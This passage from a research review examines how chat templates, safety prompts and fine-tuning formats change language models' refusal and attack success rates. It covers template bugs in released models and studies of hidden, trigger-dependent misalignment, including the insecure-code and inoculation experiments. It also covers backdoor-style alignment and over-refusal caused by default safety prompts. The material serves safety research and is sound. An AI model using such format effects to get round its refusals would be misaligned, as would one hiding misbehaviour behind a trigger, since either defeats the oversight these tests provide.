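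When tuning and deployment both used chat tokens and no safety prompt, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 20.32% to 33.39%, but the ASR on DirectHarm4 rose from 2.75% to 11.00%. When both used the safety prompt, the ASR rose more, from 0% to 18.08%, so after tuning the model with the safety prompt answered more harmful requests than the one without it. When only deployment used the safety prompt, the ASR was 1.08% and accuracy was 30.00%. On the 400 requests in DirectHarm4, an ASR of 18.08% is about 72 fully harmful replies, and 1.08% is about four.

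The table shows the ASR on DirectHarm4 for the three deployment formats that use chat tokens:

| Format in tuning | Deployed with chat tokens | Deployed with Alpaca layout inside chat tokens | Deployed with chat tokens and safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
| Plain text | 7.83% | 9.42% | 0.42% |
| Alpaca layout, no chat tokens | 4.92% | 11.00% | 0.08% |
| Chat tokens | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
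| Alpaca layout inside chat tokens | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Chat tokens and safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

Each column has a single deployment format, so differences within a column come from the tuning format. In all three columns, the model tuned in the deployment format has the highest ASR. AdvBench shows the same pattern in all five deployment formats, apart from one tie.

Tuning with plain chat tokens and adding the safety prompt only at deployment also worked with other safety prompts. One, Self-Reminder, puts safety instructions before and after the request, and another shows the model an example of a harmful request and a refusal. Using the same prompt in tuning and deployment gave attack success rates of 21.50% with Self-Reminder and 27.58% with the example. Tuning with plain chat tokens instead gave 0.17% and 0.42%.

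Tuning with one of the three safety prompts and deploying with another gave attack success rates (ASRs) between 1.58% and 10.08%. These rates are usually lower than when the same prompt is used for both, but higher than when tuning uses no safety prompt. Tuning with a safety prompt seems to weaken the model's response to safety prompts in general, as well as to the exact wording used in tuning.

Stopping the tuning early was not a good substitute for the strategy. With matching formats, accuracy and ASR generally rose together during tuning, whereas ASR under the strategy stayed low throughout. The strategy was less protective against deliberate attacks. On 100 harmful requests with suffixes that an automated search had optimized to defeat refusals, the model tuned with chat tokens had an ASR of 36.67% without the safety prompt and 15.00% with it, compared with 2% for the original model with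 the safety prompt.

### Why a safety prompt can stop working

Lyu and colleagues describe their understanding of the strategy as "quite limited". A plausible explanation is that minimizing the training loss makes the model more likely to answer after whatever text came first, because every mathematics example ends with an answer. If that text always includes a safety prompt, the model would learn to answer despite it.

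A sketch with invented numbers shows how this could produce the observed pattern. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are a sum of three parts:

s = h + f + p

Here h is 10 for a harmful request and 0 for a mathematics problem. The second part, f, is the model's general tendency to refuse in this format, and it starts at −5. The third part, p, is the effect of the safety prompt, and it is 3 when the prompt is present. Suppose tuning lowers s on mathematics problems to −8.

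Without the safety prompt, s starts at −5, and f alone must fall by 3 to bring it to −8. With the prompt, s starts at −2 and must fall by 6. Both f and p enter the sum in the same way, so gradient descent lowers each of them by 3. This leaves f at −8 and p at 0, so the safety prompt no longer has any effect.

| Safety prompt in tuning | Safety prompt in deployment | s for a harmful request | Chance of compliance |
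|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | No | 5 | 0.7% |
| No | No | 2 | 11.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 11.9% |
| No | Yes | 5 | 0.7% |

The safety prompt keeps its full effect only if the model never had to overcome it during tuning.

The measured ASRs for the five matching pairs ranged from 11.00% to 57.50%, although the sketch predicts the same ASR whenever the two formats match. Tuning Llama-2 with the safety prompt and deploying it without the prompt also did better than the sketch predicts, with an ASR of 6.83%, compared with 11.00% when the prompt was used in neither tuning nor deployment.

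Llama-2's original training may also have helped. In one stage, Meta generated safe replies using a safety prompt and then trained the model on those replies without the prompt. The model therefore learned to refuse without a safety prompt, and the one Meta later added for its published evaluations was an extra protection.

### What a mismatch costs and where it backfires

Adding the safety prompt only in deployment lowered Llama-2's accuracy by about three and a half points compared with using the same format for tuning and deployment. Accuracy fell further when the formats differed more. Models tuned in one of the other three formats and deployed with chat tokens and the safety prompt solved only 22% to 24% of the problems and were at most one point safer. The best compromise was to use the same chat tokens in both stages and add the safety prompt only in deployment.

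Some mismatches made the tuned model perform worse than the original. The model tuned with the Alpaca layout inside chat tokens solved 33.08% of the problems in that format but only 15.57% with plain chat tokens, compared with 20.32% for the original model.

A mismatch can also make a tuned model less safe. The model tuned with plain chat tokens had an ASR of 11.00% in its own format, 20.50% in the Alpaca layout inside chat tokens, and about 34% without any chat tokens. The original model was also less safe in these last two formats, so part of the difference existed before tuning.

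This is why the same grid of results can seem to support opposite advice. For a fixed deployment format, tuning in a different format reduced the ASR. But once a model has been tuned, switching the deployment format helps only if the new format is safer, for example because it includes a safety prompt the model hasn't learned to ignore.

### Other models and tuning data

Lyu and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also tuned Llama-2 on two other datasets, ChatDoctor (patient-doctor conversations) and OpenOrca (general questions with worked answers from OpenAI models). The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4. "Plain" means chat tokens without the added safety prompt.

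| Model and tuning data | Original model, safety prompt | Plain in both | Safety prompt in both | Plain in tuning, safety prompt in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 0.00% | 11.00% | 18.08% | 1.08% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.75% | 22.75% | 27.00% | 4.50% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 4.50% | 77.25% | 48.00% | 19.00% |
| Llama-2, ChatDoctor | 1.05% | 3.05% | 3.75% | 1.50% |
| Llama-2, OpenOrca | 0.75% | 36.25% | 21.50% | 2.50% |

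Among the tuned models, the strategy gave the lowest ASR in every row, but it never quite restored the original model's safety. The shortfall was largest for Mistral, which still gave fully harmful replies to 76 of the 400 requests. Mistral was much less safe to begin with, and its ASR without a safety prompt was 50% before tuning.

For some models, namely Mistral and Llama-2 tuned on OpenOrca, using the safety prompt during both tuning and deployment was clearly better than using none. With Mistral, it lowered the ASR by about 29 points, and using the prompt only at deployment lowered it by another 29. The first reduction comes from having a safety prompt, and only the second from the mismatch.

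Reversing the strategy, by tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo with the safety prompt and deploying it without, gave an ASR of 36.25%, compared with 27.25% for the original model without the prompt. Models tuned with the other two formats also had lower ASRs when deployed without the prompt. Dropping the safety prompt after tuning with it could therefore produce the least safe combination.

The evidence on accuracy is encouraging. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the OpenOrca model scored 66.04% under the strategy and 65.74% with plain chat tokens in both tuning and deployment. Mistral's accuracy on mathematics also barely changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo had little improvement to lose, because tuning had raised its accuracy only from 71.11% to 72.71%.

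The smaller differences need some caution. The ChatDoctor results involve few harmful replies, about 15 with the safety prompt in both tuning and deployment and six under the strategy. The OpenOrca results come from a single run. Neither weakness affects the main Llama-2 result, where the gap was far larger than the variation between seeds.

### Adding refusals to the tuning data

Developers can also protect refusals by including examples of them in the tuning data. Lyu and colleagues tuned Llama-2 on a mixture of mathematics problems and 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies. Adding the safety examples lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4 from 11.00% to 0.25% when both tuning and testing used plain chat tokens. With the safety prompt in both stages, the ASR fell to 2.50%. On this benchmark, the extra examples made the choice of template much less important.

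However, most of the added requests were single commands, like those in the benchmark. To test less familiar requests, the researchers wrote GSM-Danger, 100 prompts that begin like school math problems and end with a harmful request. One starts with the number of beers needed for a party and ends by asking for a post that promotes a drunk-driving competition. The original model complied with four of these prompts under plain chat tokens and none under the safety prompt.

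| Formats | ASR after mathematics only | ASR after mathematics and refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain in both | 22% | 14% |
| Safety prompt in both | 38% | 12% |
| Plain in tuning, safety prompt in deployment | 5% | 4% |

Here the added refusals had much less effect than the change of format. The test is narrow, since all the prompts ask for much the same kind of social media post and each figure comes from a single run. But it points to a realistic risk in testing a tuned model only on direct requests, because harmful requests that look like the tuning data may be the most likely to succeed.

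Research on subject matter suggests a similar conclusion. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) tuned four Llama and Qwen3 models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting. One dataset advised keeping and sharing research data. Models tuned on it applied the same advice to users' private data, and the share of misaligned answers to questions about such data rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Broader alignment tests showed no substantial rise.

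Adding general safety examples did not reliably fix the problem, even when they outnumbered ordinary examples four to one. Adding examples about privacy did reduce it. Bakman and colleagues designed the training and test questions to be similar in structure, so the size of the effect may not be typical. They also didn't vary the template. Still, their results support the idea that tuning mainly changes behaviour on inputs that resemble the tuning data in format or content.

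### Tuning newer models without chat tokens

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They trained three small models on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, formatted either with each model's chat tokens or as plain text. They then ran the same tests on both versions using the normal chat template. They didn't use a safety prompt, so the study tests the general value of a template mismatch, not the full strategy.

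Its main subject is distillation, in which a small model learns to match both the example answers and a larger model's probabilities. The results for ordinary fine-tuning are more comparable with the Llama-2 experiments. The last column measures the quality of harmless answers by how much their wording overlaps with reference answers.

| Model | Tuning format | ASR, SORRY-Bench | ASR, HarmBench | Answer quality |
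|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Not tuned | 26.72% | 12.18% | 19.84 |
| | Plain text | 27.12% | 12.19% | 24.27 |
| | Chat tokens | 28.71% | 22.50% | 29.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Not tuned | 16.04% | 11.56% | 22.35 |
| | Plain text | 28.71% | 20.37% | 23.66 |
| | Chat tokens | 53.18% | 13.25% | 30.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Not tuned | 36.29% | 17.69% | 22.46 |
| | Plain text | 35.15% | 17.75% | 23.93 |
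| | Chat tokens | 41.67% | 31.94% | 29.15 |

Tuning in plain text gave a lower ASR in five of the six comparisons and a higher one for Gemma on HarmBench. In the distillation experiments, plain text was safer in all six comparisons.

However, plain-text tuning achieved only about half of the improvement in answer quality for Llama and about a fifth for Gemma and Qwen. The models may have stayed safer partly because they learned less that carried over to the chat template. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because one of their plain-text distilled models had both lower quality and a higher ASR than a model tuned with chat tokens. But those two models also differed in training method, so the comparison is inconclusive. The OpenOrca experiment is better evidence against it, since Llama-2 kept all of its improvement on science questions and still refused far more often.

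Mixing the formats may offer a better compromise. When half the examples used chat tokens, the distilled Gemma model gained about 91% of the extra answer quality that chat tokens bring, but only about 61% of the extra ASR on SORRY-Bench. The corresponding Llama model also gained most of the extra quality, and its HarmBench ASR was lower than with either format alone. Budathoki and colleagues consider mixing a limited remedy, which is fair for Gemma but seems too pessimistic for Llama.

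### Whether a mismatch removes the damage or hides it

If tuning damages refusal mainly in the tuning format, a safe result in another format doesn't show that the damage is gone. Budathoki and colleagues checked for this by testing their distilled models with and without chat tokens. The table shows the change in attack success rate (ASR) on SORRY-Bench, in percentage points, compared with the original model in the same test format.

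| Model | Distillation format | Tested with chat tokens | Tested as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Plain text | +0.6 | +15.5 |
| | Chat tokens | +4.1 | +19.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Plain text | +3.1 | +21.1 |
| | Chat tokens | +35.3 | +51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Plain text | −1.4 | +12.7 |
| | Chat tokens | +4.7 | +9.2 |

The models distilled in plain text seem to keep nearly all their safety in the chat template but are much less safe in plain text, so much of the damage depends on the format. The models distilled with chat tokens became less safe in both formats, and the drop in safety was larger in plain text, so changing the format at deployment would not have protected them.

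The results on HarmBench are less consistent. The Llama model distilled in plain text had an ASR 17.6 points above the original's when tested with chat tokens and 2.1 points below it when tested in plain text. For Gemma and Qwen, the damage was again greater in plain text.

The models' activations are consistent with the SORRY-Bench results. Budathoki and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction in the chat format before and after distillation. After distillation in plain text, the new direction was almost identical to the old one (cosine similarity 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means they point the same way). After distillation with chat tokens, the similarity was only 0.53 to 0.75.

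Stronger evidence of hidden behaviour comes from models trained on bad examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful chat and code with undisclosed security flaws. Training on such code can make a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the code examples.

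Inoculation prompting deliberately uses different prompts in tuning and deployment. The developer tunes the model with a system prompt that makes an unwanted behaviour seem expected, then leaves that prompt out in deployment. In one experiment, the training data taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question had a particular format. Without inoculation, the model said it was Hitler in 31% of tests. The inoculated models almost never did so without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the tuning prompt. Some also did so with a similar prompt, such as "When roleplaying, be funny!"

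These experiments don't directly test the safety-prompt strategy, because mathematics problems don't contain bad behaviour for a model to hide. But the Llama-2 results show a milder version of the same problem. The model tuned with plain chat tokens had an attack success rate of 1.08% with the safety prompt and 11.00% without it. Tuning had still weakened the model's underlying tendency to refuse, and the safety prompt compensated for the loss.

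The strategy depends on who controls the template. Lyu and colleagues assume that the model's owner enforces it and that users can only write the request. This is reasonable for many chat applications, but it fails for open models, whose users can delete the safety prompt, and for services that let customers replace the system prompt.

### Whether the result holds for current models

No study seems to have directly retested the safety-prompt strategy on models from 2025 or 2026, although one may have been overlooked. The 2026 work by Budathoki and colleagues used models from 2024 with at most about three billion parameters. Evidence on how reasoning affects the strategy is also missing. A model that reasons about a safety prompt before replying might use it differently from Llama-2.

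The problem the strategy addresses remains. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well safety training survives later changes, found that tuning on harmless data still made models more harmful with little loss of ability. Its tests included Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Research on defences has been slower to move to newer models. As late as October 2026, *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) still used Llama-2 chat models tuned on GSM8K for its main results, alongside some tests with Llama-3.

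### When to use the same prompt

A matching prompt can also protect refusals. In 2024, Jiongxiao Wang and colleagues proposed Backdoor Enhanced Alignment, which adds refusals to the tuning data and puts a secret prompt in front of them. The deployer includes the same prompt with every request. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested this on a version of Llama-2 that they had safety-trained. After tuning on Alpaca data, the model's harmfulness score was 32.33% without a defence, 21.67% with added safety examples and 3.67% with the secret-prompt method. The secret prompt also lowered the model's utility score, a measure of general ability, from 5.96 to 5.26.

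In the mathematics experiment, the safety prompt came before ordinary answers during tuning, so the model learned to answer despite it. The secret prompt instead came before refusals, so the model learned to refuse when it was present. When Lyu and colleagues added refusals to their mathematics data, they put the same safety prompt before both kinds of example, so the prompt couldn't help the model tell when to refuse. This may be why the strategy still did better on GSM-Danger.

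Safety training can even work with the opposite mismatch. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with a safety prompt and tested it without one. They rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, and used the safety prompt to make safe replies more common so that there would be some to reward. On 200 harmful requests, the share of unsafe replies fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on a mathematics test barely changed.

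This benefit is not guaranteed. A standard reinforcement learning method, with the same safety prompt and reward but different training data, left the unsafe rate almost unchanged at 15.2%. Latif and colleagues also trained each version only once, used the same judge model in training and testing, and didn't measure the effect of removing the prompt. Still, their result shows that safer behaviour learned with a safety prompt can persist without it, which is useful when users may leave it out.

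Together, these studies suggest that both pieces of advice can be right, depending on the part of the template and the tuning data. The chat tokens should normally stay the same between tuning and deployment, because changing them loses much of the benefit of tuning and can make the model less safe. A safety prompt should also stay the same if the tuning data teach the model to refuse when it appears. If the data contain only ordinary answers, it is better to leave the safety prompt out of tuning and add it in deployment. This rule for safety prompts is inferred from separate experiments, none of which varied only whether refusals or ordinary answers followed the prompt.

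## Template and default-setting errors in released models, servers and experiments

Many mismatches are accidental, although a developer may also deliberately tune a model in one format and deploy it in another. For example, a conversion program may omit part of a template, a server may add a duplicate token, or an application may run at a temperature nobody chose. On one view, ordinary software errors like these cause much of the trouble with refusal in deployed models. If so, a model that received the prompt format and settings its developer intended would mostly behave as it did in testing.

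The best-known result on templates, the effect of a trailing space, began with such an error. Lin and colleagues then measured refusal with and without the error, which is unusual. Users have reported many template faults in released models, but most of these reports concern crashes, odd output or broken tool calls (a model's requests to other software, such as to run a search). The reports on Gemma 4, Qwen, gpt-oss and DeepSeek Coder do not compare refusals before and after a correction. They are good evidence that formatting errors reach users, but any effect on safety has to be inferred from controlled experiments.

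### Copies that drift from the original

Fogel and colleagues estimate that GGUF files, the format of most volunteer-made copies, make up about 89.5% of the quantized models distributed on Hugging Face. By their counts given earlier, there are nearly 60 repositories per distinct template, so a fault in a popular template could spread widely. They also note that no mechanism checks whether a redistributed copy's template matches the original.

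A correct copy of a template can become outdated because developers revise templates after release, as Google did for Gemma 4, its 2026 family of open models. Unsloth, a company that also makes tuning software, publishes converted copies of these models. According to a list of changes from the security company Palo Alto Networks, Unsloth's copy of the small E4B model received Google's new template on 17 July 2026, and its copy of the 12B model received its update on 24 July. During that week, the two copies may have formatted the same conversation differently, unless Google revised the two templates at different times.

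Some copies of a model take longer to receive template updates. In an undated exchange titled *Sync chat_template.jinja with upstream*, bmbrowning proposed updating a quantized copy of Gemma 4 26B to match Google's template, then closed the proposal because an earlier one with the same content was still waiting for approval.

Checking a copy of a template also requires a record of the original, which was often missing in 2024. Of the eight model families that Lin and colleagues examined, only Llama 3 and ChatGLM had both a published description of the training template and a template file uploaded with the model. MPT had neither, so its users had to find the format elsewhere or guess, and a wrong guess would have been hard to detect.

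### What the model reads under each fault

The question "What is the capital of France?" shows how the common faults differ:

| Fault | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| No template | The bare question, with no sign of who wrote it and no opening for a reply |
| Another model's template | The question among markers that have no reserved meaning for this model |
| Doubled beginning-of-text token | Two beginning tokens, then the correct prompt |
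| Stray whitespace | The correct prompt, with an extra space or newline where the reply should start |
| Missing end-of-turn token | The question running straight into the assistant header |
| System prompt inserted | An instruction that the deployer did not write, then the question |
| System prompt dropped | The question without the deployer's instructions |
| Server defaults in place of recommended settings | The correct prompt, but the server picks the reply's tokens differently |

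A missing template is often easy to notice because the output can be obviously strange, as when someone imports a model file into Ollama by hand and leaves the template out. The effect on refusal is less predictable. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), applying the template lowered harmful compliance for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but raised it for Qwen3-4B, so by that study's measure, leaving out the template doesn't always make a model less safe.

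Using another model's template can be harder to spot. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the formats of five chat models of similar size, and no two are the same. Qwen2.5-7B uses ChatML, which encloses the role and text of each message in reserved markers. Llama-3.1-8B uses headers, Phi-3-Mini uses simpler role tags, and Mistral-7B puts the user's message between instruction brackets. DeepSeek-7B-Chat uses only the plain words "User" and "Assistant" followed by colons.

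If software sends the ChatML version to Llama, the tokenizer has no reserved tokens for the markers and splits them into fragments of ordinary text. The words "user" and "assistant" remain, so the model may well still reply, and its answer about France will probably be correct. A developer who tests the setup with a few harmless questions could easily miss the fault.

Conversion software can cause this kind of error. In December 2025, the maintainers of llama.cpp approved a correction to the program that converts released models into GGUF files. The correction, *fix* (SmartestWashingMachine, 2025), makes the program use the template supplied with a Mistral-format model, if there is one. Previously, it apparently used one of its built-in templates instead.

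### Extra and missing control tokens

The beginning-of-text token appears twice when the template and the tokenizer both add it. The template can also add an extra assistant header if the caller requests one when the conversation already ends with an assistant message. The model's input then contains a finished answer followed by the header for a second answer to the same question.

The end-of-turn token separates the question from the assistant header in the prompt and marks where the server should stop generating after the reply. Llama 3 has different tokens for the end of a turn and the end of a text, and a server that stops only at the end-of-text token will let the model continue after its answer. The model may then invent a user message and reply to that too. If the model refused the original question but answered the invented message, a judge that reads the whole output could label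 it as either a refusal or an answer.

Missing tokens are one of the few faults for which researchers have measured harmful replies. Budathoki and colleagues removed control tokens, such as the beginning-of-text and end-of-turn tokens, from the chat template of small models they had distilled, then tested the models on HarmBench. The removals changed how much safety the models seemed to have lost in distillation, but no single token consistently accounted for the loss across the model families. This makes it unlikely that refusal in chat models generally depends on one control token. Removing tokens could affect an ordinary released model differently, because distillation had already changed the refusals of the models tested.

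### System prompts that nobody chose

A fault in the chat template of DeepSeek Coder, an open model for programming, inserted the default system prompt even though a user had tried to replace it. In *It seems that this model sometimes ignores user instruction*, an undated Hugging Face discussion, the user describes giving the model a system prompt that named it Rei and its developer FooBar. When asked about itself, the model replied that it was an AI developed by DeepSeek to answer computer science questions. After the user deleted the default instruction from the template, the model answered as Rei.

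The template's code, which the user posted in full, loops through the messages and sets a variable to "true" if it finds a system prompt. After the loop, it adds DeepSeek's default instruction if the variable is still "false". But Jinja discards a value assigned inside a loop when the loop ends, so the variable was always "false" and the template added the default every time. The model received DeepSeek's instruction first, then the user's system prompt, and then the question.

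The template is a better explanation than the one given in a reply in the discussion, that small models tuned for programming have weaker general abilities. The user sampled only one or two responses, but anyone can confirm the error by reading the code.

This case is more relevant to refusal than most, because the default instruction also has the model refuse politically sensitive questions, questions about security and privacy, and anything outside computer science. With the fault, some refusals would have come from text that the deployer never saw. Anyone running a safety test would have attributed those refusals to the model's training. Correcting the template could then have made the model look less safe although its weights were the same, but nobody in the discussion measured this.

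Developers sometimes remove a default system prompt on purpose. Meta originally included a long safety prompt with Llama 2, but in August 2023, a few weeks after the release, it recommended in its update notes removing the prompt as the default because it contributed to refusals of harmless requests. Meta documented this decision, but a deployer who updated the software without reading the notes would still have lost the prompt. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues described earlier, Llama-2-7b-chat gave a few fully harmful replies without the safety prompt and none with it.

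A system prompt can also disappear because of the program that runs the template. Templates are usually written for the Python version of Jinja, but llama.cpp has its own implementation. The developer of a corrected Qwen template reports that, in llama.cpp, a common text-replacement command silently dropped the entire message if the message began with the text to be replaced. The command removed optional tags that control reasoning, so a system prompt that began with such a tag could have reached the model empty.

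### Two templates for one copy of Gemma 4

In May 2026, an Ollama user noticed that many models behaved oddly and examined one, a quantized copy of Gemma 4 26B. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, the user reports that the GGUF file still contained Google's long template. But when Ollama downloaded the model, Hugging Face's server also sent a separate 159-byte template, and Ollama used that one. The user found the same problem in copies from several large publishers of quantized models.

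There are two templates because Ollama uses the Go programming language's template format instead of Jinja, so Hugging Face has to translate, using its *@huggingface/ollama-utils* package. A translation fault is a plausible cause, but the discussion doesn't establish it. The version of Gemma 4 that Ollama itself distributes seemed unaffected. It builds the prompt with code written specifically for Gemma 4.

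The short template's output for the question about France looks correct. It contains a user marker, the question, an end marker and the opening of the model's reply. The template doesn't handle tool definitions, images or the reasoning switch, so the faults would appear mainly in more complicated uses.

One detail could also affect a simple safety test. The template that Hugging Face sent prints the beginning-of-text token only when there is a system prompt. Unless Ollama adds the token separately, someone who compared the model's refusals with and without a safety prompt would change the token as well, and could not tell which of the two had caused a difference. (The copy of the template that Ollama displayed locally had no beginning-of-text token at all, which suggests that Ollama handles this token itself.)

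Nobody in the discussion tested refusal. The *ASCII Attack* experiment described earlier involved a template supplied by Ollama for a larger Gemma 4 model, but it gave no valid estimate of the template's effect because the harm judges were scoring degenerate text. Matching refusal phrases was not a valid substitute. It produced an estimate of 52.5 percentage points, three to six times as large as any effect found by the judges.

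Two other reports about Gemma 4 concern the reasoning the model writes before it uses a tool. A correction titled *fix*, proposed on Google's page for the E4B model, addresses reasoning that disappears from the conversation once the user sends another message. In its author's test, this loss forced the server to reprocess 27.5% of the earlier prompt. *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use* describes nearly the opposite fault in the same model's template, which may put old reasoning back into the prompt and cause the model to repeat itself word for word. The two reports could refer to different versions of the template.

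vLLM's official guide recommends a third version for Gemma 4. In *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a user reports that this template left out reasoning during tool calls, and that the problem went away when the server used the model's own template. For a model whose reasoning largely determines whether it refuses, losing earlier reasoning might matter in a long conversation about a harmful task. These reports, however, only concern the quality of ordinary tool use.

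### Corrected templates for Qwen and gpt-oss

Users often respond to a faulty template by writing a better one. *Fixed jinja chat templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 & 3.8 (v22.1)*, published in August 2026, contains a replacement by a developer called froggeric for the official templates of three generations of Qwen models. It lists 20 problems. According to froggeric, the most serious ones in the official Qwen 3.8 template are:

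- The template stops with an error if the caller turns off reasoning.
- It also stops with an error if a tool call's arguments arrive as plain text, which is how many applications send them.
- The default reasoning effort is the highest of three levels. On hard tasks, the model can use up its whole token allowance on reasoning and return an empty reply.
- In longer conversations, the template can put an empty reasoning block in front of the model's real reasoning.

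These are froggeric's descriptions, and some of the behaviour may be intentional. For example, Qwen's developers may have had good reasons to block the non-reasoning mode.

The first two faults shouldn't directly make a model less safe. A template that stops with an error produces no prompt, so the model doesn't reply, and an empty reply is harmless. But empty replies can distort a safety test. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would count an empty reply as compliance, whereas a classifier that looks for harmful content should find nothing wrong. If Qwen 3.8 ran out of tokens on many harmful requests, the two judges could give very different attack success rates for the same replies.

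The replacement template also changes the model's input in ways that go beyond fixing errors. Its default reasoning level leaves out the official default's instruction to think carefully and check assumptions. It inserts a warning after a failed tool call and a stronger one after a second failure. It also restores the mode without reasoning, which any user can switch to by typing a tag in an ordinary message, even if the deployer has tested refusals only with reasoning on.

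Some of this text probably never appeared in Qwen's safety training, so a deployer who installs the replacement to stop crashes may introduce a new configuration mismatch. The replacement comes with 34 automated checks for features such as reasoning levels, tool calls and conversation history, but none of the checks described is a test of refusal.

Corrected templates can also have bugs. The change history in *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, another copy of froggeric's work, lists a bug that caused extra newlines to accumulate when reasoning was turned off. With reasoning off, Qwen's format has an empty reasoning block just before the answer, so the extra newlines would have appeared near where Lin and colleagues' stray space had its effect. It is not known whether they affected refusals in Qwen.

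*GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template* offers a similar replacement for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. It prevents crashes when a message or its reasoning is recorded as missing, or when a list of tool calls is empty. It also adds checks against text that imitates control tokens. Unsloth, the llama.cpp developers and two individuals have revised the template since OpenAI first wrote it. The page reports tests only on llama.cpp, and none of refusal.

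The corrections for Qwen and gpt-oss mostly deal with errors that users can see. Users report crashes quickly because they stop the application. If a fault slightly lowered the refusal rate, the replies would still be fluent and plausible, and most users would have no reason to send the harmful requests that would reveal it. The lack of reports about refusal is therefore only weak evidence that template faults do not affect it.

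### A generic template for four chat models

Researchers make similar choices in their experiments, sometimes deliberately. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) used the Alpaca layout for all the models they studied, which were chat versions of Llama 3, Llama 2, Gemma and Phi-3. For the question about France, each model's prompt would contain a sentence announcing an instruction, the heading "Instruction", the question, and the heading "Response", but none of the model's own control tokens for user and assistant messages.

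To find the layers that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, Li and colleagues recorded the activations at the last prompt token in every layer. They then measured how similar the activations were within pairs of harmless requests and within pairs of one harmless and one harmful request. In the first few layers, the two kinds of pair had about the same similarity. From somewhere in the middle layers onwards, the mixed pairs were clearly less similar than the harmless pairs. This gap did not appear in the base versions of Llama 3, Llama 2 and Gemma.

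A shared layout is convenient because every prompt ends with the same token, so any difference between requests must have developed inside the model. But that token is the colon after "Response", and the work on template tokens described earlier suggests that these models normally form a refusal at their own closing template tokens. Li and colleagues might therefore have got different results with the proper templates. When they increased the weights of layers 7 to 12 in Llama 3 by 20%, the number of harmful requests that the model was inclined to answer fell from 29 to 9, but some of the original 29 may have been due to the layout.

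The layout could have a large effect. Lyu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the same four models, gave about six times as many fully harmful replies on DirectHarm4 with the Alpaca layout as with its chat tokens.

The main finding probably doesn't depend on the layout, because the chat and base models read the same text and only the chat models showed the gap. All four models still separated harmful from harmless requests without their own templates, which suggests that safety training isn't entirely tied to its format.

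### A leftover directive and unrecorded defaults

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, used an online service to test Qwen 2.5 7B on the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, with and without a safety prompt. Their software automatically inserted a directive to skip reasoning into every system message for Qwen. The directive is meant for later Qwen models, and Qwen 2.5 has no reasoning mode to turn off.

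Without the safety prompt, the model therefore still read a system message, which contained only the directive. When a caller provides no system message, Qwen 2.5's template adds one that introduces the model as a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud, but the leftover directive would have prevented this. Broadwater and Broadwater explain the problem and call the condition "no safety prompt" for this reason.

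The error doesn't undermine the comparison between the two conditions, because the directive was present in both. With 25 replies per request, the model gave at least one unsafe reply to 6 of the 313 requests with the safety prompt and 57 without it. A stray directive is unlikely to have caused such a large difference. The figure of 57 is less useful on its own, because it describes a configuration that nobody would choose to deploy.

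Broadwater and Broadwater set the temperature to 0.2 but left top-p, top-k and the random seed at the service's defaults, which they didn't record. They also have no record of the exact model version, whether the service had quantized the model, or the hardware.

At such a low temperature, a missing top-p value makes little difference to most requests, but it can matter for borderline ones. Suppose a reply can open by either refusing or complying, and the complying opening has a probability of 40% at temperature 1. At 0.2, that probability falls to 11.6%, so without a cutoff the model would comply in about one reply in nine. If the service applied a top-p of 0.8 after the temperature, the model would never comply, because the refusing opening alone would exceed the cutoff. A study looking for rare failures could then find none for this request, and anyone who repeated it with another service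 would not know why the results differed.

Fuller reporting can help. Klerings and colleagues, for example, report their system prompts as well as the decoding settings listed earlier. Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 received neutral prompts that describe a helpful assistant. The prompt for Tulu-3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, also calls the model "harmless". Most of the other families had no added system prompt.

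Tulu-3 70B had the smallest rise in harmful answers when the grammatical form of the requests changed, at 15 percentage points. A sentence in its prompt may have contributed. The study can't separate the prompt's effect from that of training, but the prompts are on record, so another researcher could remove the sentence and repeat the test.

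## Whether to fix the weights or the deployment

The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests despite lost newlines, duplicate tokens and temperatures that nobody chose, or the people who run the model can prevent these errors.

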